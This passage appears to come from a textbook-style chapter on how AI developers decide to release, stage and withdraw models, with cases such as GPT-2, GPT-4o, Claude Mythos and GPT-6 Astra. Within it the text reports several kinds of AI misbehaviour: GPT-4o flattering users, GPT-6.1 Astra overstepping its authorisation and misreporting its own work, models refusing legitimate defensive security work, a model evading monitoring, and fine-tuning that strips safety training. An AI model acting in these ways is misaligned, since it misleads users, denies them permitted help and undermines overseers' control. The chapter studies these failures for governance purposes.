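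Another part of the Act helps with the fourth criterion. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, people can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if it has a legal or similarly serious effect that harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation using the system is responsible for both this explanation and the Article 27 assessment. A developer releasing a general-purpose model does not have to do the assessment for its future customers, although it could use the same six questions for the uses it expects.

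### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A city council assesses a nearly finished product, but Stanford University tried asking similar questions before researchers had built anything. Under federal rules, American research ethics committees are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which Stanford introduced to fill this gap.

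Researchers who apply for money from Stanford's AI institute must write a short two-part statement. The first part covers the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they state a general principle for reducing each risk and explain how their design follows it. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants had mostly argued that the risks were unlikely.

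At least two academics from different fields read each proposal the institute wants to fund and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some researchers to respond. The institute does not release the money until the process is complete, though it still makes the final decision.

One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, which pupils the training data would represent, and whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to testing them with diverse groups of pupils.

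A project on detecting stress at work was harder to resolve. The researchers explained how they would protect the data they collected, but not what would happen once employers could buy the technology. They eventually agreed to describe their privacy protections in every paper and explain why these matter. The panel accepted this, although employers who want to monitor their staff can ignore what the papers say.

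In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers wrote most often about whether their data represented everyone, while the panel's most common concern was harm to particular groups.

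Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the small projects, and people from 23 of the 35 replied. Of these, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design, as did 67 per cent of those the panel had asked to respond. All were willing to go through the review again. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, however, only four people could name something specific they had changed, one of whom had reorganised the project around privacy. Another interviewee said the panel's concerns might have led to changes, but the team had already collected its data.

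The study shows that an early review can raise new questions and sometimes change a project. It had no comparison group, and it did not measure what researchers thought beforehand or whether people outside the university were harmed less. Some of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The panel had no members from the communities that the research might affect.

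Several researchers feared that a panel with the power to reject proposals would block important work because of speculative harms. Another complained that the panel had listed ethical concerns but had not helped the team decide how serious they were or whether the benefits outweighed them, a problem that more expertise might not fix.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced the same problem with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update four days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*: it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

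OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly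 covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Despite the testers' impressions, the company released the update because the numbers were positive and users in the trial had liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call".

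The A/B test was almost certain to favor a flattering model because it measured whether people liked the responses, partly through the same thumbs-up button that had helped to train the model. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this fault. OpenAI might have learned more by asking people a few weeks later whether they regretted anything they had done on the model's advice.

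The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the instructions it gives the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. A developer can delay a release for a few days while testers work out what bothers them and write a test for it, though it cannot hold back every release that makes somebody uneasy. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so delays of that length would have slowed it only slightly.

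OpenAI had a clear goal to test against, because its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Users, however, disagreed about how a model should behave. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a companion, and some of them valued the warmth that critics considered unhealthy. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

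### When people disagree about the goal

More testing can settle a dispute about facts, such as whether an AI tutor improves exam results. Suppose a trial shows that the tutor helps pupils in schools without enough teachers but also leads other schools to employ fewer teachers. Two reviewers may accept both findings and still disagree about whether to release the tutor, because one gives more weight to the pupils and the other to the teachers.

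The public is divided too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. Many were enthusiastic about AI in science and health care but concerned about jobs and national security. A developer that claims to act for "humanity" has to choose among these views, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that its choice may reflect the narrow make-up of its staff or its need for profit.

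Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people with different beliefs can look for principles they would all accept as fair, without first finding the true moral theory. He considered three ways to do this. They could look for values that many traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. Or they could combine everyone's views through a vote or some other democratic procedure.

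Reviewers can apply the veil of ignorance by asking whether they would approve a release if they might turn out to be the patient it helps, the worker it replaces or the victim of somebody who misuses it. Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the idea in experiments with about 2,500 people, published in 2023. Participants played a harvesting game and chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either maximise the group's total or help whoever was worst off. People who did not know their position in the game chose to help the worst off more often than those who did. The result may not carry over to a product launch, because the game had small stakes and real reviewers know their own position, including whether they own shares in the company.

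A fair procedure can also produce an unfair result. A majority might vote for a system that helps most people and ruins a few, so Gabriel's first approach is useful as a limit on his third. The harder objection is that a few companies still control the systems. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers call technical attempts to balance many viewpoints "pluralism washing" for this reason. If a company decides who takes part, what the options are and whether to obey the result, careful rules for the discussion will not make the process fair.

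### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

People often support the same rule for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorised agreement* in 1995 and thought it explained how judges with opposing philosophies could decide cases together. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as discrimination, to cooperate with those who worry about future catastrophes, since both groups could support many of the same policies.

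In deployment reviews, people with different goals for AI can often support the same requirement. A trade union might want a company to keep records of everything its AI agents do, so that managers cannot blame workers for the agents' mistakes. A security researcher might want the same records to catch break-ins. A reviewer can add the requirement to a release straight away, even if the two never agree about the purpose of AI.

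Groups that support the same decision for different reasons may stop agreeing when circumstances change. Suppose two groups support holding a model for 90 days, one because it wants more safety tests and the other because it wants a retraining programme for workers. After 90 days the test results are good, but nobody has set up the programme. The first group now supports the release, and the second feels cheated. Writing down each group's reasons at the start would help both see when they were likely to disagree again, though it would not settle the disagreement.

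This approach also works best for measures that place little burden on anyone. When every option harms someone, as with the AI tutor, there may be no measure that both sides accept.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, which produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The organisers kept the statements with broad support across opinion groups and trained a model on them. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written. The resulting model did about as well on language and maths as the model trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

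The organisers kept only popular statements, which removed much of the disagreement. The statements they dropped included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A release decision may depend on which of these priorities is chosen.

In the same year, Meta worked with researchers at Stanford on a different design, the *deliberative poll*. A broadly representative group answers a survey, reads balanced background material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then takes the survey again. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like people or remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it. Unlike voting on short statements, this design gives people time to think about a trade-off, but the background material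 can steer them.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was looking for ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" in ChatGPT's default behaviour. Later that year it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and compared their preferences with its own rules. It adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected others.

A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the whole population. But it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1 per cent of that population, such as people with a rare disability, so a developer would have to consult that group separately. None of these exercises asked participants whether to release a particular model, and each company could ignore the answers. A company could make an exercise more credible by saying in advance which results would change its decision.

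### Three groups and a voting cycle

Suppose a company asks the public whether to release a model to everyone, give selected organisations limited access, or hold it, and promises to do what the majority wants.

- The first group wants the benefits quickly. It ranks release first, then limited access, then hold.
- The second group wants more evidence before a wide release. It ranks limited access first, then hold, then release.
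- The third group would prefer to hold the model, but above all it dislikes privileged access. If anyone is going to have the model, it thinks everyone should. It ranks hold first, then release, then limited access.

If the groups are the same size, each pair of options has a clear winner.

| Vote | In favour of the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release or limited access | First and third groups | Release wins |
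| Limited access or hold | First and second groups | Limited access wins |
| Hold or release | Second and third groups | Hold wins |

Whatever the company does, two-thirds of the public would prefer a different option. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. If people first choose between release and limited access, release wins and then loses to hold. If they first choose between limited access and hold, limited access wins and then loses to release. If they first choose between hold and release, hold wins and then loses to limited access. A company that wanted to release the model could therefore get that result from two honest votes by leaving release out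 of the first.

Voters can also manipulate the result. In the first sequence, the first group ends up with hold, its worst option. If it votes for limited access instead of release in the first round, limited access wins that round and then beats hold.

Giving points does not produce a winner when the groups are equal in size. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, every option gets three points. If the groups make up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of voters, the cycle remains, because no group has a majority on its own. Release then has the most first choices, at 40 per cent, but limited access gets the most points, so choosing the voting method is another way to choose the winner.

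Cycles arise only when groups disagree in a particular way. If three groups ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, would produce one. No cycle occurs if every group places the options on the same line from cautious to permissive and prefers those nearer its favourite. A group that wants to hold the model would then prefer limited access to a full release. The third group's ranking doesn't fit this pattern because it also judges whether access is fair. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that people's rankings tended to move closer to a single line after taking part in deliberative polls, particularly on less familiar issues.

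Changing the options may work better than changing the voting method. If the company let public hospitals and universities apply for access on equal terms, the third group might prefer limited access to a full release, and limited access would then beat both alternatives. The company would discover this only by asking people for their reasons as well as their rankings.

### Reversible choices

People who disagree about goals may still agree to avoid mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of seriously damaging the job market. A full release gains 10 points if all goes well and loses 50 if it does not. With a six-month trial that the company can end early, the gain is 8 points and the loss is only 5, because the company stops before the damage spreads.

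The full release is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2 points on average, and the trial is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5, or 5.4. Someone who considers the damage less than half as bad, at 20 points for the full release and 2 for the trial, would value the full release at 4 points and the trial at 6. The two people disagree about whether a full release would be better than no release, but both prefer the trial.

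The result depends on the trial revealing the damage within six months and on the company being willing to stop. With the first person's values, full release becomes the better choice if the chance of damage is below about 4 per cent. Someone who objects to the product in principle would not want even a trial.

A cautious choice can be irreversible too, because a patient who dies while a company tests a medical model cannot benefit from it later. A developer can also reverse a decision without reversing its effects on other people. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not take back the advice that the new version had given. Its trouble retiring the same model that August shows that a product also becomes harder to withdraw as people get attached to it.

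### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do. By the time they know, it is part of daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem. Nobody could foresee the suburbs, traffic deaths and oil dependence that would follow, and by the time these effects were clear, whole cities depended on cars.

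Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and instead recommended choosing technologies that people can monitor cheaply and correct quickly, and keeping alternatives available. A city that kept its trams, for example, could move away from cars more easily. Bommasani and colleagues put more hope in early action. They point out that early design choices shaped the internet's later development, and recommend assessing risks while such choices are still open. The ESR also tries to assess risks early, but its panel could raise only the effects that someone could imagine.

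Fast progress in AI makes the dilemma worse. Society can agree on how to use a technology before it becomes entrenched only if

time for effects to appear + time to reach agreement < time until change becomes too costly

Suppose effects take six months to appear and people need another twelve to reach agreement. If the technology becomes entrenched after two years, they have six months to spare. If companies adopt it twice as fast, it becomes entrenched after one year, six months before people agree. Better AI can speed up adoption, but a child still takes years to grow up with an AI tutor, and people still need time to read, meet and argue during a public consultation.

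The EU's experience suggests how long agreement can take. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights will begin more than six and a half years later. On the four-month doubling trend, task length would grow eightfold in the last of those years, so an assessment of a system's effects on work would soon be out of date.

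Rapid change also gives developers an advantage over the builders of a motorway, because replacing their models every few months gives them frequent chances to correct mistakes. This helps with a model's tone or refusal rules, but much less once an employer has closed a department or pupils have stopped learning a skill because a model could do it for them.

Reviewers could therefore start with the effects that would remain after the model is withdrawn. For a tutoring system, they could ask schools to keep enough teachers to run lessons without it, and agree with parents and staff on how long this requirement should last. The schools could then drop the system if they regretted adopting it, even if people still disagreed about what AI in education is for.

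## Releasing in stages and withdrawing a model

In a *staged release*, developers widen access in steps and decide after each step whether to continue, which makes the release easier to reverse. Each stage adds new users, so it can reveal problems that earlier users would not have caused or noticed.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | Can it take the model back? |
|---|---|---|---|
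| Restricted internal use | A few of the developer's own teams | Whether the model stays within its instructions during real work | Yes, quickly |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has chosen | How well the model does specialist work, and which legitimate requests its safeguards block | Yes, but partners may rely on it |
| Paid access | Customers who apply, pay and pass any checks | How a wider range of identifiable people use it | Yes, but customers may have built products on it |
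| General release | Anyone with an account | What determined attackers try, and which rare failures occur | Yes, but over the objections of many users |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | How people modify the model | No |

Developers often skip stages. They can also put different functions at different stages, for instance by letting everyone use a model for writing but only vetted security teams use it to look for software flaws. The first stage, internal use, is the hardest for outsiders to follow. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies have become more open about their external releases, but that outsiders know far less about how they decide to use a model internally.

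### Why nobody can recall open weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Until a developer publishes the weights, it normally keeps them on computers it controls, and users send their requests there. The developer can therefore filter requests, close an account or switch the model off. After publication, people can copy the weights to any number of private machines, and the developer has no way to find or delete those copies.

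A model also loses its safeguards when its weights are published. Users can run it without the developer's filters, and they can train it further to stop it refusing requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. In the earlier weapons example, a filter reduced the added risk from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. Publishing the weights would return the added risk to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, for as long as people kept copies.

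A developer can reverse a stage of a release only while the model's weights are secure, because a leak has the same effect as publishing them. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it released the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began.

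Open weights have advantages, some of which exist because the developer gives up control of the model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face tried Anthropic's models when responding to the July 2026 attack, but they refused to help because they mistook the defensive work for hacking. The company used an open Chinese model instead. But because publication is permanent, a developer considering it should test the model without any filters, after skilled attackers have tried to train the refusals out of it. If the model is too dangerous in that condition, good results from earlier stages do not justify publishing it, because they were obtained with the safeguards on.

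### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It therefore released four versions in 2019, from smallest to largest. The first, with 124 million *parameters* (mostly weights), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

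Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, during those nine months, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface. It also monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns.

Researchers at Cornell University tested how convincing the model's fake news was. When they selected the most readable articles, people found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure was about 75 per cent for the two larger versions, similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without this selection found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. By the last stage, OpenAI therefore had some reason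 to expect that releasing the full model would add less danger than the previous release had.

Detection improved too. OpenAI's first simple detector correctly classified text from the largest version 74 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50 per cent. By November a better detector reached about 95 per cent. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that training GPT-2 further on extremist writing made its text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

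On the forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion, which had declined by May. They warned that this monitoring would probably miss skilled groups working for governments.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping a scientific result from researchers who wanted to check it. Others doubted that waiting could work. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest version, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did. Another research group argued that releasing large text generators would help defenders, because its own generator was good at detecting fake text. OpenAI replied that release also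 makes misuse easier.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, but this does not show that the stages prevented it, because the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so it could decline to release the next size but could not withdraw the sizes it had already released. Each stage also provided evidence about a smaller model than the one OpenAI was deciding on. Companies now more often keep the model on their own systems and change who can use it, which lets them withdraw it if necessary.

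### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Anthropic the first AI company to limit a new model to a handpicked group, although OpenAI had a similar arrangement, on a much smaller scale, with its four GPT-2 research partners.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains who got access and why. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, so it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first.

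The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and agreed to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million *tokens* (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

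| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Defenders need a head start |
| June | About 150 more organisations | Expansion of the same programme |
| 9 June | The public, through a restricted version called Fable 5 | The new version blocks high-risk cyber, biology and chemistry requests |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access | Each level suits a different kind of security work |

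Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports the expansion to 150 more organisations. The Next Web reports the release of Fable 5, which came out three days before a government-forced suspension.

In April Anthropic had said that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer models this capable to the public. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, which is a sensible use of stages because a mistake with a weaker model does less harm. But Anthropic did not specify in the announcement how well the safeguards had to work, so outsiders had no threshold for judging the June release.

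According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up much of a several-month lead by waiting.

Even vetted access becomes less secure as the group grows. By June Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing a password to an attacker, the chance of at least one loss would be about 87 per cent. A developer therefore still has to monitor trusted partners, because it may have vetted an organisation without knowing who is using its account.

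### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept the model's full hacking ability for a small group of "alpha testers".

The restriction was a response to Astra's test results. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a browser opened a file.

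The testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing access programme for cyber-security. Forlini reports that OpenAI would not name them. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the programme's terms prohibit users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorisation.

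The next stage was to be Daybreak Blue, a wider programme for defenders. OpenAI said it would expand access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. This is a reasonable aim but a weak criterion, because the company could decide that almost any result met it. OpenAI also sees defensive cyber-security sales as an important source of revenue, so it has a financial interest in finding that the calibration is right.

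Ordinary users faced extra checks too. The model refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky, and a monitor could stop a task if the model seemed to be acting without permission. ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might then ask users to review the action, while tasks running through other companies' software would stop. OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive work, and planned to adjust them. It also released the model gradually, which annoyed customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

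### Two decisions to hold

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did not stay reliably within its authorisation or tell users accurately enough what it had done. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent, an improvement OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

The trade-off arises when a model meets an obstacle. Suppose a customer asks an agent to update a database, but the agent lacks permission. A lazy model gives up, a better one asks for permission or finds an allowed route, and an overreaching one uses a colleague's password. Training that rewards the model for finishing tasks can encourage the overreaching response as well as the better one.

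A smaller release to trusted customers would have reduced the number of incidents but not the rate per task, because the model could overstep even when the user meant no harm. Asking customers to check the model's work would also have been weak protection, because its own account of that work was one of the problems. Withholding the model entirely is therefore easier to justify than if misuse were the only danger.

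Anthropic's hold, which Amodei made public on 30 November, did concern misuse. The company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its *misuse classifiers*, programs that check requests and answers for signs of harmful use, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as CyberScoop quotes him. The hold is separate from the training delay. It came after the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it applied to later launches.

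Anthropic may be able to fix this problem without changing the models, because it can retrain a classifier separately. It could also continue to offer a model to vetted partners, who need less filtering. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

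Amodei called the delays "costly". Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. The more important question is when the hold should end. Anthropic could publish the percentage of attacks its classifiers must stop, then let outside testers attack the old and new versions. Without such a figure, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had ended the hold because the classifiers had improved or because it had lost patience.

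### How large a stage has to be

Suppose a model deletes a customer's files without permission once in every 100,000 sessions on average. By the 3/*n* rule used for tests, the developer needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If monitoring catches only one case in five, the developer needs about 1.5 million sessions for the same chance.

| Sessions a day | Days needed if monitoring catches every case | Days needed if it catches one in five |
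|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 15 |

At 10,000 sessions a day, poor monitoring lengthens the stage from one month to five. A company that finishes a new frontier model every month or two would replace the model before the stage ended. If its monitoring caught half of all cases, the stage would take two months.

The developer gets this information by exposing the customers in the stage to harm. A stage of 300,000 sessions gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once, but about three customers, on average, would lose their files. With the poor monitoring, about 15 customers would lose their files and the developer would hear about three of them. This may be acceptable if the developer can restore the files. But no developer should use a stage to find out whether its model helps people build biological weapons. For harms that nobody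 can repair, the evidence has to come from tests and safeguards before anyone outside the developer gets access.

Expanding a release gradually can limit the damage from common faults. Suppose a developer runs three 30-day stages with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sessions a day. With perfect monitoring, the developer would probably detect harms that occur once in 10,000 sessions during the first stage, once in 100,000 during the second and once in a million during the third. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would happen about three times during the first stage. If the developer had started with 100,000 sessions a day, it would have happened about ten times on the first day.

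### When to move on and when to withdraw

A developer should write its criteria for both decisions before the stage begins.

| What to check | Move to the next stage if | Restrict or withdraw the model if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users or others | The stage has run for the planned number of sessions and harm is within the limits | One severe case occurs, or minor cases exceed the limit |
| Protection against misuse | Hired attackers fail under the conditions of the next stage | A reliable jailbreak is circulating and the developer cannot block it quickly |
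| Monitoring | It catches the agreed share of deliberately planted failures | It stops working, or the model learns to avoid it |
| Ability to stop | A drill shows that staff can cut off access within the agreed time | Staff lose control of any copy of the weights |

A material change to the model during a stage restarts the count of sessions. If the developer retrains the model after 200,000 sessions to fix a fault, those sessions are evidence about the old version, and the fix may have caused a different problem.

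For minor harms, the developer needs a threshold number of cases that distinguishes a real problem from bad luck. If the limit is one case in 100,000 sessions, a model exactly at the limit would cause an average of three cases in 300,000 sessions. It would cause seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so seven cases would be good evidence that the true rate is too high. The developer should start investigating well before the seventh case.

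Restricting a model should require less evidence than expanding access to it. Before expanding access, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable. Serious doubt about an important part of that argument should be enough to restrict the model, because waiting for proof of harm means letting somebody suffer it. The developer can lift a mistaken restriction after a few days of investigation.

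A developer can withdraw a model without switching it off entirely, by disabling one tool, returning to a smaller group of users or restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The right response depends on the fault. Disabling web access might stop an agent from breaking into other companies' systems, but it would not help if the model was giving out instructions for a weapon.

A sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm. A hospital might be relying on the model to sort urgent test results, or a security team might lose access to it during an attack. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping an older version running and telling customers in advance what could trigger a withdrawal. It also has to check the older version for the same fault before moving customers to it.

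### What early stages miss

Early users usually pose fewer risks than later ones. Engineers at a security company, for example, have professional reasons to follow the rules and can recognise a bad answer. A general release adds children, people in a mental health crisis, customers who do whatever the model suggests, and criminals trying to get around the filter. A month without incidents among 50 chosen companies provides almost no evidence about these people, and more sessions with the same companies would not help.

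One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would give access to a wider range of people and organisations. The board could also protect outside auditors, who might otherwise keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. It still could not invite criminals, so developers would need to pay skilled attackers to imitate them.

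Harms that develop slowly are harder to find in a staged release. A 30-day stage can show that an agent deletes files, but not that junior programmers stop learning to write code without it, or that lonely people come to depend on a chatbot over a year. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A developer could decide beforehand which findings would make it change the product, then follow some early users for a year after the general release. But many more people might be harmed by then.

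Selected access also gives some organisations an advantage over others. The launch partners for Mythos Preview included several of the world's largest technology companies and a major bank. Their smaller rivals had to wait while the partners secured their systems and learned to work with the model. Anthropic also included organisations that maintain widely used free software, and donated $4 million to open-source security, but a small hospital running its own outdated software would have gained little from either.

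Giving partners a head start is easiest to justify when their work also protects other people, such as fixing a flaw in a widely used browser. It is harder to justify when they use the model mainly to improve products they sell. A developer could limit early access to protective work, publish the partners' names and let similar organisations apply on the same terms. Publishing the names might show attackers whom to target, so a developer with good reason to keep them secret could give the list to an independent body instead.

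## Bringing in outside evaluators and governments

The developer decides whether its own results are good enough to continue a staged release. Outsiders can check that decision with six powers of increasing strength. They can *observe* the developer's work, *test* the model, *publish* what they find, *delay* a release for a fixed time, *block* it until the developer meets some condition, or *revoke* access to a model people already use. A body with a strong power might not use the weaker ones. In June 2026, for example, the US government revoked access to two models without publishing the criteria it had applied.

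| Arrangement | Strongest power | What triggers it | Who pays | If the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Publish | The developer's agreement | Taxpayers | It can release the model anyway |
| US testing centre | Test | The developer's agreement | Taxpayers | It can release the model anyway |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Delay, if the developer cooperates | Secret criteria | Taxpayers | No published way to appeal |
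| US export controls | Revoke | A government directive | Taxpayers | Little review by the courts |
| METR at Anthropic | Publish | A standing agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| White House Accord | Test, through audits | A company's signature | Probably the companies | No penalty |
| European Union | Block or revoke | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Taxpayers | It can go to the EU's courts |
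| California and New York | Observe, through required reports | 10²⁶ training calculations | The developer, for its own reports | The state can seek a fine |

### The American testing centre

The Biden administration founded the US government's AI testing centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI by executive order, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order gave the centre no new powers. It changes no statute and places no duties on companies, according to *What's In A Name* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

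CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so CAISI can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. It can also test in classified settings, which few private evaluators can do.

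The US government's AI-testing unit used to publish some of its findings. In June, White House officials told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unit kept testing models for the government, but the public could no longer see the results. A company can still ignore the results, and because they are no longer public, it doesn't have to explain why.

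The centre is also small and has had trouble keeping a director. The White House forced one out in April after only days in the job, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that political staff will soften its findings to suit the industry.

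### Thirty days before release

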